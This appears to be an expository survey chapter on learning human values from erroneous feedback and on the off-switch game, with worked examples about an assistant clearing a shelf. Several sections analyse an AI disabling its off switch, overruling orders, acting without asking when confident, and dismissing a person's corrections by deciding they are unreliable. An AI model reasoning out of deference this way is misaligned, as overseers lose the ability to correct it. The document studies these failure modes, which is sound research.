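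*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the statistics of RLHF, describes models that give each rater their own rationality coefficient, β. The size of β depends on the unit used to measure value, so the data can show that one rater is twice as reliable as another but not how reliable either is. Some models let β vary with the type of question, since a person may judge medical answers well and legal ones badly.

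Liu and colleagues consider choosing which values to learn a harder problem than fitting a richer model. A developer may want the average person's values, those of a subgroup, those of each individual, or a compromise that nobody finds terrible. A rater's departure from the average counts as an error if the developer wants the average person's values, but it is part of what the AI should learn if the developer wants each individual's.

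### Questions with known answers

The assistant can measure a person's accuracy, without assuming that most people are right, by asking questions it already knows the answers to. Suppose the person has said "stop" once and then answers three of these test questions correctly. The coin-flipper would do this 1 time in 8, and the liar 1 time in 1,000. The probability that the person is always right rises from 0.27 to 0.80, the probability that they are lying falls below 0.01, and the probability that clearing the shelf is good drops from 0.62 to 0.16. The first test question would also expose a liar who reverses every verdict, which repetition never does.

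The calculation assumes that people treat test questions like any others. A liar who recognises a test can answer it honestly and still lie about the shelf. A person who wrongly believes that the assistant will shred the papers can pass every test on other subjects, so a test is little help in judging a doubtful verdict unless its questions are on a closely related subject.

It is also hard to find a question about someone's values with a known answer. A factual question, such as which of two files is the original, tests knowledge and honesty but doesn't reveal the person's preferences. Some preferences are nearly universal, and an assistant can safely assume that the owner doesn't want the flat flooded. But almost everyone answers questions about these preferences correctly, so they test attention and reveal little about the person's judgement in difficult cases.

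A trusted judge could supply the answers instead, as when a hospital compares junior doctors' diagnoses with a senior doctor's. But when the judge is wrong, people who answered correctly are marked wrong. If a senior and a junior doctor are each right 90% of the time and err independently, the junior will appear to be right only 82% of the time.

Later outcomes seem more promising as evidence of reliability. If the assistant clears the shelf with permission and the owner is dismayed that evening, the permission was probably a mistake. But if the assistant obeys a "stop", the papers stay where they are and nobody learns whether the owner would have been pleased. An obedient assistant can therefore estimate how often a person wrongly approves, but it has much less evidence of how often they wrongly object. Occasionally the owner will clear the shelf themselves a week later, which is some evidence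 that the "stop" was a mistake, though they may have changed their mind.

The owner's dismay in the evening is also a judgment, and it may rest on a false belief, such as thinking the papers are gone when they are in a cupboard. It is usually sensible for the assistant to treat the evening judgment as correct and use it to test the morning one, but it cannot justify doing so from the two judgments alone.

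### What behaviour cannot settle

Each way of checking a person's reliability depends on something the answers can't provide. Repeating a question works only if the person's values stay the same in between, comparing people works only if their errors are independent and most of them are competent, and testing a person works only if someone already knows the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any values fit a person's behaviour when paired with a suitable planner (a model of how the person turns values into actions), so more data can't remove this dependence.

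The always-right hypothesis, with values chosen to fit, is one of these pairs. It assigns a value of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and pairs those values with a planner that always picks the best option. It therefore fits any behaviour. If the person says "stop" on Monday and "go ahead" on Tuesday, then under this hypothesis they value having the shelf cleared on Tuesdays. Mixed answers to the same question count against the always-right hypothesis only if the assistant has already excluded values of this kind.

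The 2017 essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a "fully rational" pair, in which the person always picks the best option by their own values, and a "fully anti-rational" pair, in which the person has the opposite values and always picks the worst option. Both pairs predict the same behaviour. A more realistic account, with ordinary values and ordinary biases, also has a reversed version that matches its predictions.

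The essay also describes a simple agent that presses the first of two buttons until an outsider presses a third, marked X. The agent then switches to the second button. Perhaps it wanted to press the first button and X overrode its wishes, as coercive brain surgery might. Perhaps it wanted to press the second all along and X freed it from a tiresome obligation. Or X may have changed what it enjoys. An observer who knows the agent's entire program still cannot tell which happened. An assistant has the same difficulty when a person drops an objection after talking to a colleague. The colleague may have pressured them, reassured them or changed their mind.

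The potential loss is large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an AI does, its choice is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some set of values consistent with the person's behaviour.

Their argument against preferring simple explanations has two parts of unequal strength. The first is a proof that holds for any reasonable programming language. If an account of a person, however realistic, consists of a planner and some values, running the planner on the values produces the person's behaviour, and a few more lines of code turn that behaviour into the always-right pair. So the always-right pair is never much longer than the shortest account. The same is true of the anti-rational pair and the planner that ignores values.

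The second part, that a realistic account is much longer than these, is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with the anchoring bias, in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to include a view of what is rational where people disagree, as Americans and Indians did when they explained the same behaviour. The behaviour itself contains none of this information, so including it makes the account longer.

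Even if the conjecture were false, the reversed twin would still be about as short as the realistic account. Penalising explanations that take longer to compute doesn't solve the problem either. The result doesn't establish how many assumptions an AI needs, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope a few would let it infer the rest from data.

### Learning people's errors from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests how far a system can get with very few assumptions about those biases. The paper begins with a student who starts writing a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An AI that assumes noisy rationality cannot tell whether the student wanted to finish sooner and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it. An AI that assumes people overvalue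 the present might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the person's whole planning process, rather than choosing a bias in advance. They assumed that people plan the same way across similar tasks. That alone does not rule out the anti-rational pair, so they needed a further assumption and tried two candidates for it.

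In one version, the system first learned the planner from tasks where it knew the person's values. It then kept the planner fixed and searched for the values that best explained the person's behaviour in new tasks. This is the same as the known-answer check, but with entire tasks instead of test questions. In the other version, the system didn't know the person's values in any task. It assumed that the person was close to rational, so it learned the planner and the values together while keeping the planner close to optimal.

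The simulated people moved around small grids with good and bad squares. Some underestimated the chance of slipping into danger, some overestimated it, some planned only a few steps ahead, and some gave in to small rewards on the way to larger ones. Learning the planner could lead to better inferences than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network was an imprecise planner, and this worsened the inferences far more than learning the bias improved them. An exact model with a slightly wrong assumption about human rationality did better. Shah and colleagues concluded that, at least for the foreseeable future, systems would need a middle ground between learning from data and building in known human biases.

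The imprecision was an engineering problem with the networks of 2019, and better networks may have reduced it, but they will not remove the need for known values or near-rational people, which follows from the logic of the problem.

Later work has mostly stayed on the middle ground. Chan and colleagues told their simulated observers about the person's bias. In one of their examples, a rational person avoids a hole whatever the nearby rewards are worth, so an observer can't tell from their path which reward they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference. The per-rater models that Liu and colleagues survey fit even less of the planning process, only a reliability for each rater, or for each rater and type of question.

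### Adding assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing assumption a normative assumption. It favours one combination of values and planner over another that predicts the same behaviour, so no observation could confirm or refute it. People can only judge it by whether they would accept the description of human values it gives.

One possible assumption is that expressions of regret are true. Suppose someone receives either a sword or a phone at random, and says they are happy with the sword but would be unhappy with the phone. They may prefer the sword and say so, or prefer the phone and misreport it. The assumption rules out the second explanation, but it doesn't prove that the person is rational. They might want the sword, try to lie about it, and tell the truth by mistake.

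More evidence helps once the assumption is in place. If the person also repeatedly goes out of their way to get the sword, an account in which they are competent at everything is simpler than one in which they are competent at getting swords but hopeless at lying. A preference for simple explanations can now help choose between these accounts, because the assumption has fixed the direction of the person's values.

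People don't always express regret honestly. Someone who dislikes a present from a beloved aunt will still say they are delighted. If the assumption that expressed regret is honest has to list every situation where people are merely polite, it becomes as complicated as the account of human error it was meant to replace. An AI that relied on regret alone might also try to prevent people from expressing it. Developers would have to balance the assumption against others, or ask people when their regret is sincere and assume that those answers are reliable.

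An observer could also examine how the person's mind reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win, and have judged from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. She makes the same call in both cases, though she wants opposite outcomes. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether the decision used an estimate based on the cards or one based on Bob's manner. This works only if the parts of the program represent what their names suggest, and the parts of a human brain aren't labeled.

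### Letting people correct the interpretation

A more ambitious proposal is to let people correct the assistant's model of their errors as well as its acts. The owner of the papers might say, "This morning I thought you meant the shredder," or "I refuse everything when I'm tired, so ask me again after dinner." The assistant would then revise what it learned from earlier objections and interpret later ones differently. It would never treat any feedback as certain, so all of it would stay open to reinterpretation, including feedback about how to interpret other feedback.

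Children learn a language in much this way. Nobody can give them a complete set of rules, and the speech they hear contains mistakes, but they learn to tell a slip of the tongue from correct usage. They also pick up advice about how to learn, such as whose grammar to copy.

Standard Bayesian learning handles this kind of correction poorly. Suppose an assistant gives a probability of 0.25 to each of four error models. Two of them are nearly the same, "objections before nine o'clock are noise" and "objections before breakfast are noise". The person rejects the first. If the assistant simply deletes it and rescales the rest, the second rises to 0.33, although the person would obviously reject that one too. A useful system has to learn what was wrong with the rejected model and apply the lesson to similar ones. An early formal design fell short of the proposal because it used a fixed rule to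 turn each correction into a change of belief, and no later correction could alter that rule.

The obvious objection is that this leads to a regress, because a correction is also feedback, which the person may have given in error or in bad faith. The assistant needs an error model for corrections, then another for corrections to that model, and people are likely to give worse feedback as the questions become more abstract. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies at every level. An honest person and a consistent liar would both tell the assistant "I mean what I say", so hearing it doesn't change the odds of which one the person is.

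Supporters of the proposal reply that the assistant can apply what it learns at one level to the others. If it discovers that a person answers carelessly when tired, it can take this into account for their verdicts, their corrections, and anything they say about their corrections. It then needs only a finite amount of feedback.

A simpler reply is that the interpretation may only have to be good enough. An assistant with a decent idea of what being helpful means could do well without a perfect theory of human error. Noisy rationality may succeed largely because it never treats a choice as certain. On this view, the assistant can assign a very low prior probability to a person reversing everything they say, since hardly anyone does, and use corrections for mistakes people can notice and describe, such as mishearing a plan.

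This reply is persuasive for everyday errors. It is weaker for an AI that searches hard for whatever scores highest under its interpretation, because the search will tend to find the cases where the interpretation is wrong. The office assistant that keeps inviting the manager bases its whole plan on one such mistake.

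## Deciding whether to stop, ask or go ahead

After interpreting a person's feedback as well as it can, an assistant still has to decide what to do. It can clear the shelf without asking, leave the papers alone, or announce its plan and let the owner decide. Asking helps only if the owner is likely to choose better than the assistant would, so the decision depends on how sure the assistant is and how often the owner is wrong.

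### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this choice into a small game in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an act worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, for instance by disabling its off switch, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
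- It can announce the act and wait. The person then either allows the act, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

As in other assistance games, the robot shares the person's payoff, so it has no interest in staying on for its own sake.

Without asking, the robot can act, which is worth E[U], the average value of the act under its beliefs, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It chooses whichever is larger. If it instead waits for a rational person to decide, the person will allow the act exactly when U is positive. If the robot would otherwise have acted, waiting prevents the act in every case where it is harmful and still allows it in every case where it is good. If the robot would otherwise have switched itself off, waiting adds every case where the act is good. Waiting is therefore never worse than deciding alone, and it is better on average whenever the robot thinks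 U could be either positive or negative.

In the shelf example, acting without asking is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Waiting for an owner who is always right is worth 0.8, because the owner removes the expected loss of 0.4. An assistant that was 99% sure the act was right would gain only 0.02 by waiting. An assistant that was completely sure would gain nothing, which is the root of the problem of fully updated deference.

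The argument works only if the person's choice depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth half of E[U], and the robot would do better to choose for itself. The coin-flipping owner's choice doesn't depend on U either, so deferring to them is worth 0.2, half of 0.4.

The game also lasts only one round. A robot that could do other useful things tomorrow has a reason to stay on even after a person rejects today's plan. Giving the person a third answer, "not that, but stay on", removes much of this problem. A rational person who still chooses "off" is indicating that none of the robot's other plans is worth waiting for.

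### Adding mistakes

For a person who errs, let π(U) be the probability that they allow an act worth U. The robot's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

The robot should wait when Δ is positive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out Δ for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². Their second theorem gives:

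Δ = σ² E[π̇] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π̇ is the slope of π, or how fast the probability of permission rises as the act gets better, and E[π̇] is the average of that slope over the robot's beliefs. C is the event that the person corrects the robot by overruling what it would have done alone. |μ| is the absolute value of the mean.

The proof uses the fact that, for a normally distributed U, E[U × π(U)] equals μE[π] + σ²E[π̇]. If μ is positive, the robot would otherwise act, so Δ is that sum minus μ, or σ²E[π̇] − μ(1 − E[π]). A correction here means that the person presses the switch, which has probability 1 − E[π]. If μ is negative, the robot would otherwise switch itself off and get 0, so Δ is σ²E[π̇] − |μ|E[π], and a correction means that the person allows the act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues match the two cases to the wrong signs of μ in their proof sketch, but the theorem is correct.

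The first term is the robot's expected gain from the corrections not being random. It grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the person's choices follow the value of the act. The second term, |μ| Pr(C), is the loss the robot would expect if the corrections were random. If the average slope is negative, as it would be for a consistent liar, both terms make waiting worse.

Suppose the robot's beliefs have the same mean (0.4) and variance (1.44) as in the shelf example but are normally distributed, and the person is noisily rational with β = 1. The average slope is then about 0.19, so the first term is 0.27. The person overrules the robot 42% of the time, so the second term is 0.17. Waiting is worth about 0.10 more than acting. If the standard deviation were 0.3 instead of 1.2, the first term would fall to 0.02, the second would be about 0.16, and waiting would be worth about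 0.14 less than acting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the second situation with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about its task, and the toddler could hardly recognise a fault in its driving or respond sensibly to one. Showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible because the child's ability to reason is limited. This objection would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

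Under the formula, greater uncertainty gives a robot more reason to ask, which makes it easier to correct than an overconfident one. But a robot that knows nothing about what people want can't choose sensible plans to propose. In simulations where the robot received a noisy report of the person's preference, it was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Adding more uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but lowered the value it produced, especially when it had more acts to choose from.

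### What the owner's answer is worth

In the off-switch game, the person's answer is binding once the robot has chosen to wait. An assistant could instead treat the answer as advice, updating its beliefs and then doing whatever looks best. The two arrangements can have very different values in the shelf example:

| The owner is | Acting without asking | Obeying the answer | Treating the answer as advice |
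|---|---|---|---|
| always right | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| confused | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| lying | 0.4 | −0.28 | 0.68 |
| one of these, with weights 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.452 | 0.452 |

In the first three rows, the assistant knows what type of owner it has. It can ignore the coin-flipper's advice and do the opposite of what the liar recommends, as long as the liar doesn't adapt. If it had to obey the liar, it would usually skip good acts and carry out bad ones.

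In the last row, the assistant doesn't know the owner's type, and advice is worth no more than a binding answer because the assistant would follow the advice anyway. After a "stop", the probability that clearing the shelf is good is still 0.62. But a bad act loses twice as much as a good one gains, so acting is worthwhile only if that probability is above 2/3, and going ahead would lose 0.14 on average. An assistant can therefore have a good reason to obey a "stop" even when it believes the person is probably wrong. If it could find out the owner's type before asking, the average value would rise from 0.452 to 0.628, which gives some measure of the value of checking reliability.

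If the owner errs at the same rate e on good and bad acts, obeying them is worth 0.8(1 − e) − 0.4e, or 0.8 − 1.2e. This exceeds the 0.4 from acting alone only if e is below one third. The mixture of three owners errs 29% of the time, so obeying gains only 0.052 over acting alone. Asking would be a mistake if the interruption harmed the owner by more than that. Few people would keep an assistant that asked before moving each sheet of paper, even though it would never do anything unwelcome.

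The assistant's confidence matters as much as the owner's accuracy. With the same payoffs and a binding answer, asking is best only when the probability of a good act lies between two limits:

| How often the owner is right | Leave the papers alone below | Clear the shelf without asking above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| 71% | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.67 |

An assistant that is 80% sure should ask an owner who is right 71% of the time. If it became 85% sure, it should stop asking, even though the owner is just as reliable.

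None of this depends on a normal distribution or a particular formula for human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) showed that five numbers determine the robot's choice for any beliefs about the act and any pattern of human error: the probability that the act is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the person's accuracy in each case.

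Their method replaces a person who makes mistakes with a perfectly rational player whose goals are sometimes the opposite of the robot's. When their goals match, neither has any reason to resist the other. When they are opposed, the person loses whatever the robot gains. The model is fully game-theoretic because both players always pursue their goals competently. It also treats confusion and lying alike, which is reasonable when the person gives one binding answer, because only the error rates affect the result. The difference between confusion and lying matters when the assistant has to predict the person's next answer.

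A robot that would otherwise act should wait if the losses the person prevents outweigh the gains they block:

P(bad) × P(stop | bad) × average loss > P(good) × P(stop | good) × average gain

In the shelf example, the mixture of owners prevents losses of 0.2 × 0.71 × 2 = 0.284 and blocks gains of 0.8 × 0.29 × 1 = 0.232, a difference of the same 0.052. A cautious owner who stops 90% of bad acts and 30% of good ones improves on acting alone by 0.12. A polite owner who stops 60% of bad acts and 2% of good ones improves on it by 0.224. The polite owner allows more harm, but their switch is worth more here because they rarely block the good acts that the assistant usually proposes.

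### Why advice can't hurt and a switch can

The table's advice column never falls below 0.4 because, in general, the assistant can't expect to lose by listening to advice. After hearing an answer, it can still do whatever it would have done without one, and it changes course only when the answer makes another option look better. I. J. Good proved a version of this result in 1967. His proof doesn't cover a binding switch, because the switch removes the option of carrying on anyway.

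*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses this difference to challenge the hope that uncertainty will make AI systems defer. Neth adapts an example from Stuart Russell in which an assistant, Rob, considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer always matched her preference, she would approve the booking 90% of the time, and those bookings would be worth 45 on average. Asking would then be worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob would ask.

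Now suppose her answer is misleading with probability ε, because Rob mishears her or she is lying or deceiving herself. The value of obeying her becomes 40.5 − 41ε, which falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. At an error rate of 2%, Rob would rather book without asking. He would still be willing to hear Alice's opinion, but only because he could ignore it, and he would make the booking whatever she said.

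The error rate Rob can tolerate depends heavily on his initial beliefs. In Russell's original version, the booking is worth between −40 and 60, so Rob is much less sure that Alice will like it. He would defer to her as long as she was wrong less than about 31% of the time. For any error rate above zero, Rob stops asking once he is confident enough that Alice will like the booking.

One answer is that Rob is right not to defer when Alice is likely to be mistaken. Neth accepts this if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the AI was made uncertain because nobody could write down the correct values for it, and writing down the correct initial beliefs about those values may be just as hard. If Rob's initial beliefs were strange enough, he would make a terrible decision even if his reasoning had no errors. Neth borrows another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that would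 permanently turn the sky orange. An assistant that was confident in this plan and thought people might misreport their wishes could carry it out without asking anyone.

Designers also cannot easily avoid the problem by making an AI believe that people never mislead it, because such an AI would do badly at anything that requires an accurate picture of human behaviour, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy.

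Neth also doubts that every AI would value advice. Good's proof assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer not to hear evidence that could mislead it. An agent that expects to make mistakes when it updates may also do better without the evidence, and exact updating takes too much computation in many realistic problems. Neth does not estimate how often these cases would arise, but he argues that a single failure could be irreversible and that misleading statements are too common for anyone to assume that failures will be rare.

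I think his argument succeeds against the claim that uncertainty guarantees deference. But it doesn't show that advice is safer than a binding switch, because advice is only sure to be harmless if the assistant's error model is accurate. In the earlier example of suspicion, the owner is honest and right 90% of the time, but the assistant assigns a 0.3 probability to the owner lying. It expects 0.392 from obeying and 0.4 from acting alone, so it has an incentive to disable the switch. If it treats the owner's answer as advice, it will clear the shelf whatever the owner says. That is actually worth 0.4, while obeying would have been worth 0.68. A binding switch protects people from an assistant that misjudges them, but it loses the most value when the assistant's low opinion of them is correct.

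### Obedience over many orders

An assistant that hears many orders can learn from them as well as choose which to follow. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compared a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to infer what the person wants. In each round the person orders one of several acts, and the robot decides whether to comply. As in Lang and Forré's model, the value of an act is a weighted sum of its features. The person knows the weights but sometimes orders the wrong act.

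If the robot's model is correct, its best policy is to choose the act with the highest expected value, averaged over its beliefs about the weights. Milli and colleagues proved that this policy never does worse on average than obedience. Obeying every order is the best policy only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, the robot can do better than the person's own decisions. For example, it can learn from many orders that the person cares about quiet, then decline the occasional order that would make a lot of noise.

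The advantage comes with a loss of obedience. As the robot learns the weights, it follows orders less often, until it complies only when the order is the best available choice. An error-prone person can eventually gain more from such a robot, but their orders carry less information, so the robot takes longer to reach that point.

Milli and colleagues then gave the robot a faulty model. In their simulations, the robot chose among ten possible acts, each with ten randomly generated features. When its model included extra, irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient than it should have been, but it still did better than one that followed every order. When the model left out features that the person cared about, the robot was less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than one that always obeyed.

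Suppose an owner tells an assistant to clear half a shelf, perhaps because the other half holds old letters they want to keep. The assistant assumes that tidiness is the only thing the owner might care about. On that assumption, it should clear everything if the owner likes tidiness and nothing if they dislike it. Clearing half would be as good as the alternatives only if the owner didn't care at all, so the assistant will overrule the order.

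They propose a check for such orders. The robot starts by obeying every order for a fixed number of rounds. For each order, it finds the weights that best explain that order alone, then checks whether the ordered act is the best one under those weights. If the model contains the right features, it almost always should be. If it often isn't, the robot concludes that something is missing from the model and goes on obeying. Otherwise it begins to use its own judgement. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

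The check relies on estimating the weights by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed orders most probable and ignores prior beliefs. An AI using this method follows a first order whenever some set of weights could justify it. If the person is noisily rational, a wrong guess about β doesn't affect the AI's choices, because it changes the size of all the weights but not the ranking of the acts. The theoretically best policy has neither property, and Milli and colleagues did not know of a similar check for it.

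A robot can fail to notice a missing feature if another explanation fits the orders. For example, the owner who objects to deleting duplicates because they mistake them for originals gives consistent orders, and a robot could explain them all by concluding that the owner likes duplicates. The simulated people also made only noisily rational errors. Milli and colleagues recommend aiming for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but building current ones to err on the side of obedience.

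### When the AI knows something the person does not

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows how good the act would be, but an assistant may have read files or run tests that the person hasn't seen. In *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) gave each side information the other lacks. They found that an AI could do better by sometimes acting without asking, even if the person was perfectly rational.

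In their main example, a person wants an assistant to run code that deletes some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy code written for 1.0 or modern code written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
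| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person has to decide without knowing which code it has. Their best rule is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The assistant could instead run legacy code without asking, since the worst result is a mild failure, and ask only about modern code. This is worth 7/4 on average. The person keeps the same rule but now applies it only to modern code, where it is always right.

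The assistant can always defer without loss if the person has all of its information, and it never needs to defer if it has all of the person's. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information can make the assistant ask less. In a second version of the example, there are three operating systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant to always ask. If they can see the full number, the best plan is for it to run one type of code without asking and ask only about the other. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the person controls fewer of the decisions.

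Letting the assistant and the person exchange a few messages can also reduce how often the assistant asks, but full disclosure by the assistant works better. In the first example, if the assistant told the person which code it had, the person could approve exactly the two good combinations. The assistant could then leave every decision to the person, and the result would be worth 2, more than the 7/4 from sometimes acting alone. An assistant should therefore try to share its better information before using it to justify acting alone.

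The plans in which the assistant skips asking give the best average payoff by definition, but Garber and colleagues argue that they can still be a concern because the payoffs may leave out some of what people care about, possibly including having the final say. Their results assume that asking doesn't itself lower the payoff, that the game lasts one round and that the person and the assistant can find the best joint plan. They also leave open how often situations like their examples occur in practice.

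### When a rational person can't get through

A person can lose control of an assistant that takes everything they do into account. In the block-building example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a robot that initially gives shape A a probability of 1/4 still builds shape B after the person puts a block at the side.

If the person wants A, their other move is no better. A block on top is right only for B, so it makes the robot sure that they want B. The person gets the wrong shape whichever move they choose, even though listening doesn't make the robot worse off on average by its own estimate. The same thing happens whenever the robot's initial belief in A is below 1/3.

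As before, the robot can fix this by treating each move as a deliberate signal. To work out what a move signals, it imagines a literal-minded robot that usually, but not always, does what its beliefs favour. A person is slightly more likely to get A from that imagined robot by placing a block at the side, and slightly more likely to get B by placing one on top. The real robot can therefore read "side" as A and "top" as B, so a rational person can get either shape whatever the robot believes at the start.

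Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this one round of reasoning gives the best possible result in games where every goal has its own signal and the person can send it without making a worse move. In other games, the person might have to make a bad move to be understood, or two goals might share a signal.

The proof also assumes the person is perfectly rational. When the robot starts with a low probability for A, the advantage of sending the right signal can be tiny. It shrinks exponentially as the imagined robot becomes more reliable at following its beliefs, so the person would have to notice ever smaller differences. Putting their block at the side is a good move for someone who wants B, but if they did it without thinking about signals, they would get A instead. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the robot would still be easier to steer than a literal-minded one, because it responds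 more strongly to what people do. Their evidence is the proof and calculations for the block example, so it remains unclear how well people would learn to use the signals.

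## Recognising when an agent explains away every correction

The more confident an assistant is, the less an objection changes what it does. In the shelf example, an assistant 80% sure that clearing the papers was good would leave them alone after one "stop". Suppose instead that it were 99% sure, with the same beliefs about the owner, who might always be right, answer by coin flip, or reverse 90% of their verdicts.

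| | Before "stop" | After "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| clearing the shelf is good | 0.99 | 0.976 |
| the owner is always right | 0.50 | 0.017 |
| the owner is confused | 0.40 | 0.680 |
| the owner is lying | 0.10 | 0.303 |

The "stop" counts against the act as strongly as before, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, but the odds started at 99 to 1 in the act's favour and still strongly favour it. The probability that the owner is always right falls sharply, because such an owner would object to a plan like this only 1 time in 100, while a coin-flipper would object half the time and a liar 89% of the time. Acting without asking is worth 0.97 on average and obeying the owner's answer about 0.70, so the assistant has no reason to give the owner a binding switch. If it only asks for advice, it will clear the shelf whatever the owner says.

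The lost trust carries over to later disagreements. The assistant now gives the owner's next verdict only a 39% chance of being correct. If the owner objects to an unrelated plan that the assistant is also 99% sure of, its confidence in that plan rises to 99.4%. After objections to ten such plans, it is 99% sure that the owner is a liar.

### When losing trust is justified

This reasoning is sound if the assistant's confidence is accurate. Suppose it makes 10,000 proposals to the assumed mix of owners, and 99% of the proposals are good. The owners will object about 2,940 times, but only 71 of the objections will be to bad acts. Obeying every objection would block about 2,870 good acts.

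Now suppose the assistant is just as confident, but only 60% of its proposals are good. The owners will object about 4,580 times, and 62% of those objections will be to bad acts. The assistant makes the same calculation as before and dismisses them just as readily. It judges the owners using the very belief they dispute, so its low opinion of them is no more credible than that belief.

An overconfident assistant can mistake an owner who is always right for one who objects at random. If half of the assistant's plans are bad, an always-right owner will object to about five plans in ten. The assistant expected such an owner to object to almost none, so it will end up more than 99% sure that the owner is deciding by coin flip.

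The assistant needs evidence for its 99% confidence that doesn't depend on its own opinion of the plans, such as a record of how similar plans turned out. Without that, the owner's objections, which the assistant has already explained away, might be the only sign that it is overconfident.

### Judging sources by whether one agrees with them

Philosophers who study testimony have built formal models of this kind of reasoning. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*, assume that a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random. Erik Olsson's model (2011) allows every degree of reliability, from always right to always wrong. In both models, an agent revises its beliefs about a claim and its source together, as the assistant does. The agent can lose trust in the source in either model, but only in Olsson's can it treat "stop" as evidence that it should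 continue, because the worst source that Bovens and Hartmann allow is uninformative.

The experimental evidence is mixed on which model describes people better. Collins and colleagues found that participants could take a source's claim as evidence that the opposite was true, which fits Olsson's model. An experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch supported Bovens and Hartmann's model.

A listener who can't check a source against known outcomes, such as a juror hearing a witness, can use expectation-based updating, which means trusting the source more when it says what the listener already expected. In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) used simulated agents to study how well this strategy works.

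In the simulations, an agent heard ten reports from one source about a single claim. It started undecided about the claim and expected the source to be right about two thirds of the time. An agent that revised this trust after each report ended up with beliefs hardly more accurate than those of an agent that kept it fixed at 0.66. Both did poorly when the source was usually wrong. Because the agent started with some trust, it tended to believe the first false reports. Later false reports then matched its beliefs, which made the source look reliable.

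Merdes (2018), in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, reports that revising trust in a source according to how expected its reports are can beat a fixed guess about its reliability if the agent's background knowledge is accurate enough, but fails systematically in unfavourable conditions. Knowing how often claims of a given kind are true improved the agents' estimates of their sources' reliability. But when nearly all or nearly none of the claims were true, the agents virtually ignored the reports. In those cases, if the source was highly reliable, revising trust did worse than leaving it fixed, even though the background knowledge was correct. An assistant that is 99% sure of its plans would probably ignore disapproval in much the same way, even from a highly reliable person.

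One cause of the poor results is a shortcut in how these agents keep track of their beliefs. After a "stop", the assistant's opinions of the act and the owner are linked, but the simulated agents drop such links. They store one belief about the claim and another about the source, and treat the two as independent when the next report arrives. The shortcut does a lot of damage if the assistant asks about the same shelf several times and the owner always says "stop":

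| Number of "stops" | Act is good, keeping the link | Trust, keeping the link | Act is good, dropping the link | Trust, dropping the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.976 | 0.017 | 0.976 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 0.968 | 0.027 | 0.985 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.933 | 0.066 | 0.999 | under 0.001 |

Trust here means the probability that the owner is always right. With the link, repeated objections slowly restore trust, because an owner who answered by flipping a coin would probably have said "go ahead" by now. Without the link, the assistant counts its original confidence again at every step, so each objection makes it more confident in the act. The figures assume that the owner's answers are independent, but an assistant that grows more confident each time someone repeats the same objection has probably made this mistake.

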